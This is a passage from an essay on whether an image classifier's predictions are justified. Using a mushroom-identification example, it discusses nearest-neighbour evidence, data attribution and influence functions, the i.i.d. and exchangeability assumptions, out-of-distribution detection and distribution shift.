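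Chen and Shah concede that *C* and α are usually difficult to estimate from real data. If they assume only that the average label approaches η(*x*) as the neighbourhood shrinks, they can still show that some distance is small enough, but they can't determine that distance. They find clusters more useful in practice. In forecasting, product recommendation and outlining organs in medical images, nearest-neighbour methods provably succeed if the data form well-separated groups and most of an input's neighbours come from its own group. Species could provide such groups for mushrooms. Whether photographs of different species are well separated is a local fact of the kind Norton requires.

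### Choosing a distance

The discussion so far has taken ρ as given. Suppose the developers record each mushroom's cap width and stem height in centimetres. The forager's mushroom measures 8 by 10, an edible training example measures 8 by 13, and a poisonous one measures 10 by 10. The poisonous example is 2 away and the edible one is 3 away, so the nearest neighbour is poisonous. If the developers record cap width in millimetres instead, the poisonous example is 20 away and the edible one is still 3 away, so the nearest neighbour is edible.

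The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that any two things are similar in some respect, so calling them similar means little until we say how. A bystander who notices colour may find two suitcases alike, while a pilot who cares about weight may not. The forager's mushroom is similar to edible mushrooms in some respects and to poisonous ones in others.

Sapir (2025), in *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples*, argues that practical machine learning relies on an implicit assumption that close cases probably have similar labels. Sapir uses this assumption to reconstruct several popular methods, including nearest neighbours, decision trees and naive Bayes, which combines evidence from each feature separately. But these methods use very different kinds of closeness. The reconstruction of naive Bayes takes one feature at a time and compares a case with all training cases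 that share its value for that feature. Two mushrooms with brown caps therefore count as close when the feature is cap colour, however much they differ otherwise. Sapir may well be right that people make the assumption, but that isn't a reason to believe it for a particular measure of closeness.

The forager needs a distance that a program can compute from the photograph and that still reflects how much two mushrooms differ in how poisonous they are. If we defined the distance as that difference itself, the smoothness premise would be true by definition and closeness would be perfect evidence, but nobody could measure the distance without first testing her mushroom. Chen and Shah observe that practitioners often choose distances ad hoc, and that a poor choice can make prediction impossible. They recommend looking at the neighbours of wrongly labelled validation examples for clues to a better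 distance.

### Distance in a network's own layers

Virani and colleagues looked for neighbours in the late layers of a network, where distance tracks the labels. But when the network mislabels a photograph, the photograph tends to be close to training examples with the label it was wrongly given.

How much evidence the neighbours provide depends on how often they would match a wrong label. Suppose all twelve neighbours match the predicted label in 95% of cases where it is right and 90% of cases where it is wrong. Seeing all twelve match then raises the chance that the label is right from 98% to only 98.1%. With an independent measure of distance, all twelve might match a wrong label in only 10% of cases, and the same observation would raise the chance to 99.8%.

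*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats this dependence as an advantage. For each output of a language model, its method lists the training texts represented as most similar by the model's encoder, the part that turns text into numbers. The prediction uses the same encoder, so the list reflects how the model represents the text. This makes the list useful for understanding the model, but poor independent evidence of whether the output is correct.

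### What adversarial examples show

The forager could avoid this problem by comparing pixels directly, since pixel distance doesn't depend on the network. Adversarial examples support a narrower conclusion than the common one that pixel distance is meaningless.

A simple classifier could multiply each of 150,000 pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and answer "edible" if the total is positive. An attacker then lowers each value with a positive weight by 0.004 and raises the rest by the same amount. Nobody would notice this change, which is about one step on the 256-step scale that screens use. Yet the total falls by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004, or 6, which is enough to turn a fairly confident "edible" into an equally confident "poisonous". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.015. The attacked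 picture is closer to the original in straight-line distance than a copy with one white pixel turned black.

Small differences can also grow across the layers of a deep network. Virani and colleagues derive a limit on how far apart two neighbours in one layer can be in the next. If each of ten layers can double the distance between two inputs, that distance can grow about a thousandfold.

The attack changes the classifier's label, but the picture still shows the same edible mushroom. So a tiny pixel distance can be excellent evidence about the mushroom even though it is poor evidence about the classifier's output. If the original picture were in the training set, a search by pixel distance would find it and return the correct label.

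A new photograph is almost never that close to an old one. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one square swaps black and white at every pixel, although the pattern looks the same. Similarly, moving the camera slightly can put two pictures of the same mushroom far apart in pixel values. The distance between ordinary photographs may therefore depend more on position, background and light than on species.

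### Between the training examples or beyond them

In high dimensions, a new photograph almost never lies between training photographs, where we could fill in its label from those around it. To lie between them, it must at least stay within their range on every feature. If there are *n* training examples and the data are i.i.d., the new photograph falls outside that range on any given feature with probability 2/(*n* + 1). With 10,000 training photographs and 100 independent features, it stays within the range on all of them 98% of the time. With 150,000 independent features, the chance is about 1 in 10 trillion. Real pixels are far from independent, which makes the true chance larger, but lying between the examples in the full sense (being a weighted average of them) is a much stricter condition than staying within their range.

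Predicting labels for photographs outside the range is extrapolation in a geometric sense. This doesn't make the forager's label less trustworthy, because the held-out photographs also lay outside the range and the classifier still labelled 98% of them correctly. It also doesn't make her photograph out-of-distribution, since the calculation assumed i.i.d. data. But she can't argue that her mushroom must be edible because it lies between edible ones, unless she means between them in some layer of the network, where the distances again depend on what the network has learned.

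### Evidence for us and influence on the model

Whether the twelve photographs are evidence for the forager is a separate question from whether they influenced the classifier. A field guide picture that had no influence, because the developers never used it, can still be excellent evidence. If a training photograph is mislabelled, it can strongly influence the classifier and mislead the forager. Any one of twelve nearly identical photographs may have made no difference, because the network would have learned the same thing from the other eleven.

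Influence matters to someone who wants the examples to be what the classifier based its label on, and not just a reason the forager finds afterwards. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* states that its lists report similarity and are not meant to show influence.

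The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model. Let *L* be the loss, a measure of the model's error on one example. Leaving out training example *z* raises the loss on a new input *x* by roughly

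(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where ∇*L* lists how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. The training example has a large influence if it pulls on the same weights that matter for the new input, and if those weights are easy to move.

Suppose a model consists of a single number, the share of poisonous mushrooms in its training set. If one of ten mushrooms is poisonous, the number is 0.1. Removing that mushroom lowers the number by 0.1, to 0, while the influence function estimates a drop of 0.09. These estimates are less reliable for neural networks, because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop before then.

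There is also more than one kind of influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a training example's influence depends on which behaviour we measure, what we do to the example and how the model then learns. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute the quantities accurately. When they ranked examples by the effect of one small training step, the ranking was almost unrelated to the one based on fully retraining with slightly altered weights on the examples. They also show that similarity is an unusual kind of influence. It measures how much a new input's score would rise if we adjusted the model's last layer to raise the training example's score, regardless of that example's label. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show whether the example trained the model to predict "edible" or "poisonous".

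### How well attribution finds the examples that mattered

The best results come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which computes the influence function exactly by tracing each example's effect through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training images, retrained it, and compared the actual losses with their predictions. The correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model trained on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

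This success comes partly from asking a more precise question. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and ask how that particular model would have turned out with different data. Their method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard procedures don't.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that MAGIC can break down over long training runs. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then checked MAGIC's predictions by retraining without some of the text. Over a full run of about 30,500 steps, 45% of the scores grew so large that they overflowed. After a correction that prevented this, the correlation between predictions and results was only about 0.2, which was not distinguishable from chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger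 model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise reports that one main kind of error in related methods depends on the length of training and the size of the steps.

Lee and colleagues also compared runs that differed in their random choices, batch size or training algorithm. Which individual blocks of text mattered most in one run had almost nothing to do with which mattered most in another, with correlations of at most 0.09. The kinds of text that mattered were much more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up more than twice their usual share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the researchers removed all the worked examples from a later stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of text at random. (The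 worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of their effect may have come from teaching the format.)

If mushroom classifiers behave the same way, it would be strange for the forager's justification to depend on how much her twelve photographs influenced the label. Two classifiers could learn from the same photographs and give her the same label, but different photographs could have influenced it in each case because the developers shuffled the data differently. Her evidence about the mushroom would be the same in both cases. Her label seems more likely to depend on photographs of a certain kind, such as those of one species, than on any particular twelve.

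Other experiments test whether the examples that score as influential are related to the output. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They examined cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the relevant pattern when it was the one in "There are few cars". The highest figures for three other patterns were between 30% and 51%, and for facts the figure was at most 35%. These scores came from comparing each correct sentence with an incorrect one, which requires already knowing the right answer.

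Many of the remaining sentences were loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But for facts a model had learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects. A sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France may make a model more likely to answer "Paris", but it isn't evidence that Paris is the capital of France. So even when attribution correctly identifies which sentences influenced a model, it may not give the user a reason to believe the output.

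Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts so that they knew which documents it could have learned each one from. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK, a leading attribution method, found the right document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. Similarity in the model's final layer was poor at identifying the right documents throughout, while a simple search for shared words did well because the invented names were distinctive.

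They traced much of the failure to the usual loss, which gives each word a weight of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the trained model assigns to that word. Once the model assigns a probability of 99% to the word that states the fact, that word's weight is only 0.01, and the rest of the document outweighs it. When they removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. This is a reason for caution about the forager's photographs. Where many examples teach the same thing and the model has learned it well, her evidence may be strong, but standard attribution methods are likely to miss the examples it came from.

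### Testing whether closeness is evidence

The developers could use held-out photographs to test whether neighbours are worth consulting. For each one, they would record the network's confidence, the distance to the nearest training photographs and their labels. They would then compare error rates between photographs with the same confidence but different neighbourhoods. If the network mislabels 1% of photographs with close, unanimous neighbours and 2% of the others, about 2,300 photographs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If there is no difference, the neighbours add nothing to the confidence score. Repeating the test with a distance that mycologists chose without using the network would show whether that independence makes neighbours more informative.

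A random test set may contain few pairs of species that differ by one small sign, so the developers should also photograph known pairs for testing. If the distance measure places an edible species close to a poisonous one, a forager who finds either should not rely on the labels of nearby training examples, even if such labels predict well for other species.

Testing whether the twelve photographs influenced the prediction requires retraining. The developers could train ten networks with the photographs and ten without them, varying the random choices each time. If all twenty label the forager's mushroom "edible", the label probably didn't depend on the photographs, though they could still be good evidence that it is right. If only the ten trained with the photographs do, the label depended on them, and the forager would have even more reason to ask an expert whether the photographs were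 labeled correctly.

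## When does a new input count as i.i.d. with the training data?

Whether inputs are i.i.d. depends on the process that produces them, so it isn't a property of any single input. You can see the color of a ball from an urn, but not whether someone drew it at random. The forager could examine every pixel of her photograph without learning whether it comes from the same distribution as the 10,000 test photographs. If a Dane and an Oregonian took identical pictures, the Danish error rate would apply to the Dane's label but not the Oregonian's.

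Once we have chosen a distance measure, a photograph's distance from the training examples depends only on the photograph and those examples, so it can be near or far whichever distribution it comes from.

| | Same distribution as the test photographs | Different distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Near the training examples | A common chanterelle that a Danish user photographs in daylight | Oregon's poisonous lookalike of an edible Danish species |
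| Far from the training examples | A rare Danish species that happens to be missing from the training set | A ceramic garden toadstool |

Using an input's distance from the training examples to judge whether it comes from the same distribution would wrongly exclude the rare Danish species and include the lookalike. Including the lookalike is more dangerous, because the 2% doesn't apply to it and nothing in the picture shows this.

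A strange enough picture can still count against the i.i.d. assumption. But improbability alone can't be the reason, because every exact picture is extremely improbable, even an ordinary one of a chanterelle. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) describes the usual rule, Cournot's principle, which is to choose in advance a set of outcomes that is improbable under a hypothesis and reject the hypothesis if one of them occurs. Developers who knew that the Danish collection almost never contained garden ornaments, and had decided beforehand to look for them, could reject the i.i.d. assumption after seeing one.

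### How often an i.i.d. input is new

An i.i.d. input can belong to a class that is missing from the training set. Suppose experts have labeled 10,000 training photographs by species, and 120 of the photographs each show a species that appears in no other photograph. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next photograph shows an unseen species is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

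The reasoning relies on exchangeability, which means that any of the 10,000 photographs was equally likely to have come last. The last photograph shows a new species exactly when its species appears nowhere else in the set, and this is true of 120 of the photographs. Strictly, 120 in 10,000 estimates the chance of a new species after 9,999 photographs. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give a bound on the resulting bias, which is 0.02 percentage points here. They also searched for better formulas with a program that mutates and selects candidates, and the formulas it found usually had about 80% of the Good–Turing estimate's mean squared error.

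Chance contributes more to the estimate's error than bias does. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/*n*. For 10,000 photographs, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, though it should be smaller when so few species appear only once.

About 120 of the 10,000 test photographs probably show species missing from the classifier's training set, and the 200 total mistakes include any made on these. If it mislabelled all 120, it made only 80 mistakes on the other 9,880, an error rate of 0.8%. A forager who learned from an expert that her species was missing from the training set should stop relying on the overall 2% error rate, because photographs of such species are a better reference class for hers. Her photograph would still be an i.i.d. draw.

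Machine learning papers often use the terms differently. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "out-of-distribution" only for inputs whose class didn't occur in training. If our classifier named species, the rare Danish mushroom would be out-of-distribution in this sense, even though the process that produced it hadn't changed.

### Drawing the sample by a known design

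The best reason to treat a new case like the tested cases is that the tested cases are a random sample from a population that includes the new case. Zhang and Lee (2023), in *Design-based individual prediction*, show that a known selection method can replace the i.i.d. assumption. They treat every case's features and correct answer as fixed, so only the choice of sample is random.

Suppose a wood contains *N* = 1,000 mushrooms. We weigh *n* = 100 of them and predict that each of the others weighs as much as the sample average. If the weights are i.i.d. with variance σ², the squared errors on the unweighed mushrooms have an expected total of

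(*N* − *n*)(1 + 1/*n*)σ².

If we instead drew the 100 mushrooms at random, with every set of 100 equally likely, the same formula would hold with σ² replaced by the variance of the 1,000 actual weights (computed with *N* − 1). In both cases the sample variance is an unbiased estimate, and if it is 400, the expected squared error is 404 per mushroom. But the i.i.d. calculation relies on an assumption about how the mushrooms grew, while the other relies only on how we drew the sample, which we know.

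The chances in the lottery can also be unequal, as long as we know them. Suppose the wood has 100 mushrooms beside the path and 100 among the trees. We photograph each mushroom by the path with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/10, and end up with 50 and 10. An existing classifier mislabels one of the 50 and three of the 10, or 6.7% of the sample. A mushroom photographed with probability π represents 1/π − 1 mushrooms that we didn't photograph, so each one by the path represents one and each one among the trees represents nine. We therefore estimate 1 × 1 + 3 × 9 = 28 errors on the other 140 mushrooms, or 20%. In Zhang and Lee's simulations with mildly unequal chances, their estimate of a selected predictor's mean squared error averaged 8.42, while the true error averaged 8.57.

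The guarantee covers only the population that we sampled. It doesn't cover next year's mushrooms, and it may not cover one that the forager picks in the same wood on the same day, because she picks mushrooms that look good to eat and perhaps photographs only those she can't name. The relevant population is therefore the photographs that people submit to the classifier, which may show a different mix of mushrooms from the one that grows in the wood.

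That population can also react to the classifier. Suppose users photograph only difficult species once they have learned the common ones from the app, and the share of difficult photographs rises from 10% to 60%. A classifier that gets 1% of common-species photographs and 11% of difficult ones wrong would see its overall error rate rise from 2% to 7%. Seldin gives spam filters as an example of a deliberate reaction, since spammers change their messages to get past the filter. I.i.d. sampling therefore also requires that predictions don't influence which inputs arrive later.

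### Data that nobody designed

Most large data sets aren't random samples. In *No free delivery service*, Nickel (2024) describes data as "passively collected" when developers take whatever a social system produces, such as the film ratings that people chose to post. He asks whether testing a model on those ratings can measure how well it predicts every user's opinion of every film, with all user-film pairs counted equally.

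Suppose each rating is a user's generosity multiplied by a film's quality. Anna gives one film 4 stars and another 2, and Ben gives the first film 2. Ben's rating of the second film must then be 1, because his ratings are half of Anna's. But if Ben hasn't rated anything, he could rate either film anything, and no test on the existing ratings can show whether a model predicts his ratings correctly. If *k* factors shape people's tastes, Nickel's condition requires each user and film to have at least *k* ratings linking it to others that also meet the condition.

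On most platforms, a few people post many ratings and most people post few, so the share of users who can meet the condition falls quickly as tastes become more complicated. For a distribution matched to Book Crossing, a collection of book ratings, Nickel calculates that this share is at most 59% with 10 factors, 11% with 20 and 0.2% with 100. Collecting more data in the same way helps very slowly. In another of his examples, with ten million items, it would take at least 2 × 10²¹ observations on average to see a randomly chosen item once.

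He also used MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, to construct 100 complete tables of ratings, each with 50 factors, that all matched the known ratings almost exactly. For half of the missing ratings, at least two of the tables differed by more than 77% of the full range. A held-out test uses only known ratings, so it can't show which table is right.

Nickel's theorem gives equal weight to every table that fits the data and has at most *k* factors. This resembles the weighting in the no-free-lunch theorems, but the limit on factors makes the result more relevant to practice. Someone who knew more about people's tastes could reject the equal weights.

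The choice of target population matters even more. If we want to know how well a model predicts the ratings that people will later post in the same way, the data come from the right distribution, and Nickel agrees that the test can be valid. Similarly, testing a mushroom classifier on photographs from the web may give a trustworthy error rate for the kinds of mushroom that people like to post. A forager who wants to identify any species in any forest needs the error rate for a different population.

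### When people record different things

The information that reaches the classifier can change even if the mushrooms stay the same. Zaffalon and Miranda (2009), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, construct a case in which accuracy on certain inputs is 100% in testing and 0% in use. In a version of this case with mushrooms, a mushroom is edible if it has either a red cap or a ring on its stem, but not both, and some users leave the stem out of their pictures.

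| Mushroom | Correct label | What the test photographs show | What photographs show in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | Poisonous | Cap and stem | Cap and stem |
| Ring only | Edible | Cap and stem | Cap and stem |
| Red cap only | Edible | Cap, no stem | Cap and stem |
| Both signs | Poisonous | Cap and stem | Cap, no stem |

In the test data, every photograph of a red cap without its stem shows an edible mushroom. The classifier learns this and is right about every such photograph in the held-out set. After deployment, users leave out the stem only when the mushroom has both signs, so the classifier is wrong about every such photograph, even if the mushrooms themselves are i.i.d. throughout.

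Nobody could detect this change from a picture that shows a red cap but not its stem, because such pictures look the same in both settings. A batch of photographs would reveal it, because some would show red caps with bare stems, which never appeared before.

Zaffalon and Miranda think that a stable recording process is often a stronger assumption than a stable world, because people decide what to report. They propose considering every possible value of the missing information. If nobody recorded whether the red-capped mushroom has a ring on its stem, a cautious program would give no verdict, because a ring would indicate that the mushroom is poisonous and a bare stem that it is edible.

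### What one photograph can show

How far any test can succeed with one photograph depends on how different the two distributions are. The total variation distance between distributions *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over sets *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcomes.

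Suppose a test reports "different distribution" whenever the photograph falls in some set *A*. If the photograph comes from the Danish distribution *P*, the test raises a false alarm with probability *P*(*A*). If it comes from the Oregon distribution *Q*, the test misses it with probability 1 − *Q*(*A*). The two error probabilities therefore add up to

*P*(*A*) + 1 − *Q*(*A*) = 1 − (*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)) ≥ 1 − TV(*P*, *Q*).

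Tests that use random choices can't do better, because they only average over tests of this kind.

For example, suppose 50% of Danish mushrooms have brown caps, 40% white and 10% red, while in Oregon the figures are 30%, 40% and 30%. The distance is 0.2. If we can see only cap colour, the best test flags red caps as coming from Oregon, which gives false alarms for 10% of Danish mushrooms and misses 70% of Oregon ones. These error rates add up to 80%, hardly better than the 100% we would get by guessing without the photograph.

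With 100 photographs from the same place, it is easy to tell whether that place is Denmark or Oregon. If we report "Oregon" when at least 20 of them show red caps and "Denmark" otherwise, we are wrong about 0.2% of the time when the photographs come from Denmark and 0.9% of the time when they come from Oregon. The forager can't use this test with only one photograph, but the developers receive thousands.

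More photographs don't help when the distributions differ only in their labels. If the poisonous lookalike replaced its edible double everywhere and nothing else changed, the distance between the two distributions of photographs would be 0. Only labelled cases from Oregon could reveal the change. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a related limit on how well we can monitor systems observed only under some conditions. If the systems are often used under other conditions, two of them can match on all the available data even though only one has stayed within its original range of behaviour. Any test then raises the alarm equally often for both, unless we assume some link between the observed conditions and the new ones.

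### Betting against exchangeability

The developers can test whether a sequence of photographs is exchangeable without knowing what the new distribution looks like. For a sequence of fixed length, Vovk describes a measure of evidence called an e-value. We compute this nonnegative number from the whole sequence, and its average is at most 1 under every exchangeable distribution. A large e-value is therefore evidence against exchangeability.

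A betting test builds up such evidence one case at a time. It could work as follows:

1. Start with a stake of 1 krone and the 10,000 test photographs.
2. When a new photograph arrives, rank it by strangeness among all the photographs so far. The measure could be its distance from the nearest training example, and a coin toss settles ties and the middle place.
3. If the photograph falls in the stranger half, multiply the stake by 1.5. If not, multiply it by 0.5.
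4. Repeat with the next photograph, and reject exchangeability if the stake ever reaches 20 kroner.

If the photographs are exchangeable, each new one has an even chance of falling in the stranger half, whatever the earlier ranks were. The bets are then fair, so the expected stake stays at 1 krone. If the stake ever reaches 20 kroner with probability *p*, someone who stops betting at that point can expect to have at least 20*p* kroner. So *p* can't exceed 1/20, however long the test runs.

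Suppose that after a change in users, 80% of the new photographs fall in the stranger half. The stake then grows by a geometric average of about 20% per photograph and reaches 20 kroner after about 16 photographs, even though none of them would have been convincing alone.

A high stake shows that exchangeability failed somewhere in the sequence, but not which photographs came from elsewhere. A low stake proves little, because the measure of strangeness may miss the change. For example, it wouldn't rank photographs of the poisonous lookalike as strange. The developers would also hide the change if they shuffled the Danish and Oregon photographs together before running the test, because shuffling would make the sequence exchangeable.

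Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than i.i.d. Suppose each autumn is wet or dry with equal probability, and 30% of mushrooms are poisonous in wet autumns and 2% in dry ones. To someone who doesn't know the weather, the mushrooms of one autumn are exchangeable but not independent, since each poisonous one makes a wet autumn more likely. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence can be described this way, with a distribution chosen at random and the cases then drawn i.i.d. from it. Vovk points out that a test can't reject the i.i.d. assumption for infinite sequences without also rejecting exchangeability, because a set of outcomes that is improbable under every i.i.d. distribution is equally improbable under any mixture of them.

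A finite sequence can be exchangeable without its examples being independent. If the developers chose exactly 5,000 edible and 5,000 poisonous mushrooms and shuffled them, the result would be exchangeable, but independent draws would give that exact split less than 1% of the time. The difference seems to matter little for prediction. Vovk reports a result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman that any method of making prediction sets that is valid for i.i.d. data can be converted, with little loss of precision, into a conformal method, which requires only exchangeability.

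### Detectors for single inputs

Many researchers have tried to build programs that flag individual out-of-distribution inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most of these detectors measure something other than whether an input came from the training distribution. Some measure how far an input's features in the network are from those of the training examples. Others measure the network's confidence in its label, which can be low for an ambiguous photograph from the training distribution and high for a photograph from elsewhere.

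In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A detector based on distances between the network's features rated a random dog picture as more unusual than a random picture from the three trained classes only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. The researchers also tested detectors based on uncertainty with 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, these detectors also accepted over 60% of out-of-distribution images on average.

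Suppose 1% of the photographs that users submit are foreign, and a detector flags 40% of those and 5% of the rest. Only about 7% of the photographs it flags are foreign, as are about 0.6% of those it doesn't flag. The forager therefore learns little about where her photograph came from, whether or not the detector flags it.

Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the features of both ordinary and foreign images, which no real detector could do. Even with features from a very large network, its score on a difficult set was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. They call this gap irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a classifier that wasn't limited to straight boundaries might do better.

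Learning the training distribution and flagging inputs to which it gives a low probability doesn't work in general. Li and colleagues explain why with an example in which each input is one number. Ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among ordinary inputs, so this method treats them alike. But 2 is about seven times as common among foreign inputs as among ordinary ones, while −2 is about 400 times rarer. We therefore need to know something about the other possible sources of an input to judge whether it came from the training distribution.

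Theoretical results also support this. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier result about tests that reduce an input to a single score. For almost any such score, some distribution other than the training distribution produces the same distribution of scores. If the score were a photograph's average brightness, for instance, we could replace pictures of chanterelles with equally bright pictures of death caps, and a brightness test would not detect the change.

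Fang and colleagues prove that no program can learn to detect foreign inputs from ordinary examples alone for every pair of distributions. Roughly, this is because the training data are the same whatever foreign inputs turn up later, so the program has to choose a rule without information about which mistakes it will cause. Overlap between ordinary and foreign inputs is one obstacle, but learning can be impossible even without it. They also find conditions under which learning is possible, for example when foreign images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style.

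Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of examples must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can vary between cases. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which is the weaker requirement. But developers who don't know which case they are in may not know whether they have enough examples.

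Detectors that adapt to new inputs without labels face another limit. Suppose a group of unusual photographs begins to arrive. They might show Danish mushrooms after a wet summer, or they might come from Oregon, and the photographs could be the same in both cases. A detector that flags them raises false alarms in the first case, and one that accepts them misses foreign inputs in the second. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that if such a detector must keep its false alarm rate below α, and a share π of the inputs is foreign, the power it can retain in the worst case is at most

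α / (π + α(1 − π)).

With a limit of 5% and a tenth of the inputs foreign, this is about 34%.

A detector may still be useful for garden ornaments and other inputs that look nothing like mushrooms. For the lookalike, the forager's phone is probably more useful than any detector because it records that she is in Oregon.

### What population do prompts come from?

The relevant population is harder to identify for a language model. It learns from web pages, books and other text that people mostly wrote for one another, then answers prompts that people write for the model. Developers usually train it further on example prompts, but these may not be a random sample of what users will ask. The words within a conversation also depend on one another, so at best whole conversations could be independent draws.

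*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) treats the training data as an i.i.d. sample and applies the Good–Turing estimate to it. If a fifth of the statements of some kind in the training text state facts that appear there only once, about a fifth of new statements of that kind from the same source would state facts the model hasn't seen. The estimate doesn't measure the share of users' questions that are about unseen facts. That share would be higher if people mainly ask a model about things they couldn't easily find elsewhere.

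Nickel also applies his theorem to question answering. He represents facts as combinations of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Socrates is mortal", and counts all possible combinations equally. Recorded facts are mostly about a few popular subjects, so a test based on them can't measure how well a model does on the rest. But hardly anyone needs a model that is equally accurate on all combinations, since most are nonsense. The theorem is a good reason to distrust claims that a model can reason about anything, but a weaker reason to distrust its answers to common questions.

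A benchmark score also has a population, which is the set of questions its compilers might have chosen. Seldin adds that many research groups try their methods on the same public data sets and publish the best results, so many popular data sets are heavily overfitted. A high score may therefore be partly luck and may overstate performance even on new questions of the same kind.

A model's uncertainty identifies unfamiliar text no more reliably than unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with 96% accuracy on its own test set. Detectors that accepted 95% of ordinary inputs also accepted more than 92% of those from each of two other collections. One collection uses the same task with different sentences, so accepting its inputs may be harmless. But a user couldn't tell from the model's confidence whether the test accuracy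 applied to her prompt.

A company that runs a language model could define the population as all the conversations its users have in a given month. It could then draw some at random and have experts grade the answers. The resulting error rate would apply to that month's conversations, whatever the model was trained on.

### Checking the photographs people submit

The developers of the mushroom classifier could do the same by drawing photographs at random from those that users submit and having experts examine the actual mushrooms. About 500 photographs would give them an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. Unlike tests that use only photographs, this check could reveal the poisonous lookalike if it were common enough, because experts would supply the correct labels. The developers would have to follow up with every user they selected, because the sample would no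 longer be random if only users who were happy with the app sent in their mushrooms.

Between such checks, a betting test could run on all incoming photographs and show when a new labelled sample is needed. Sorting the results by region, month and phone type would show which users the Danish figure applies to.

The most useful sample for the forager would come from Oregon. If experts found 10 errors in 500 randomly chosen Oregon photographs, the error rate there would be between about 1% and 3.6%, with 95% confidence, and she could rely on that figure without asking whether Oregon resembles Denmark. If they found 60 errors, she would know that the Danish figure was wrong for users like her. Either result would apply only to the season when the developers collected the sample. For the next autumn, she would need a new sample or some knowledge of what changes from year to year.

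## What justification remains when the assumption fails?

Usually nobody has sampled the place where the forager is. Her error rate and twelve photographs come from Denmark and may not apply there. How much they still support the prediction depends on what differs between the two places.

### Four ways the closed world breaks

Different changes break different premises of the arguments from reliability and from nearby examples.

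| What changes | Example | Premise lost from the reliability argument | Premise lost from the local-support argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | Users photograph more rare species | Her photograph comes from the tested distribution | Perhaps none, though rare species have fewer close examples |
| The link between input and label | A poisonous lookalike replaces an edible species | Her photograph comes from the tested distribution | Close photographs usually share a label |
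| The set of classes | A species turns up that no training photograph shows | Her photograph comes from the tested distribution | Some training photographs are close to hers, or close ones share its label |
| Independence | The test set has 50 photographs of each mushroom | The test photographs are independent draws | Twelve neighbours are twelve separate pieces of evidence |

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. The local-support argument can still hold in this case. Twelve photographs of chanterelles are as good evidence about a chanterelle in a wood full of rare species as in any other wood. A change in the relationship itself is worse, because the old examples may now support the wrong prediction. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which mutated so that many of its early symptoms lost their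 predictive value.

A change in how common each species is can also change the link. Suppose an edible and a poisonous species look the same in photographs. The edible one is 50 times as common as the poisonous one in Denmark, but the two are equally common in Sweden. A photograph of one of these mushrooms then has about a 2% chance of showing the poisonous species in Denmark and a 50% chance in Sweden, although neither species has changed.

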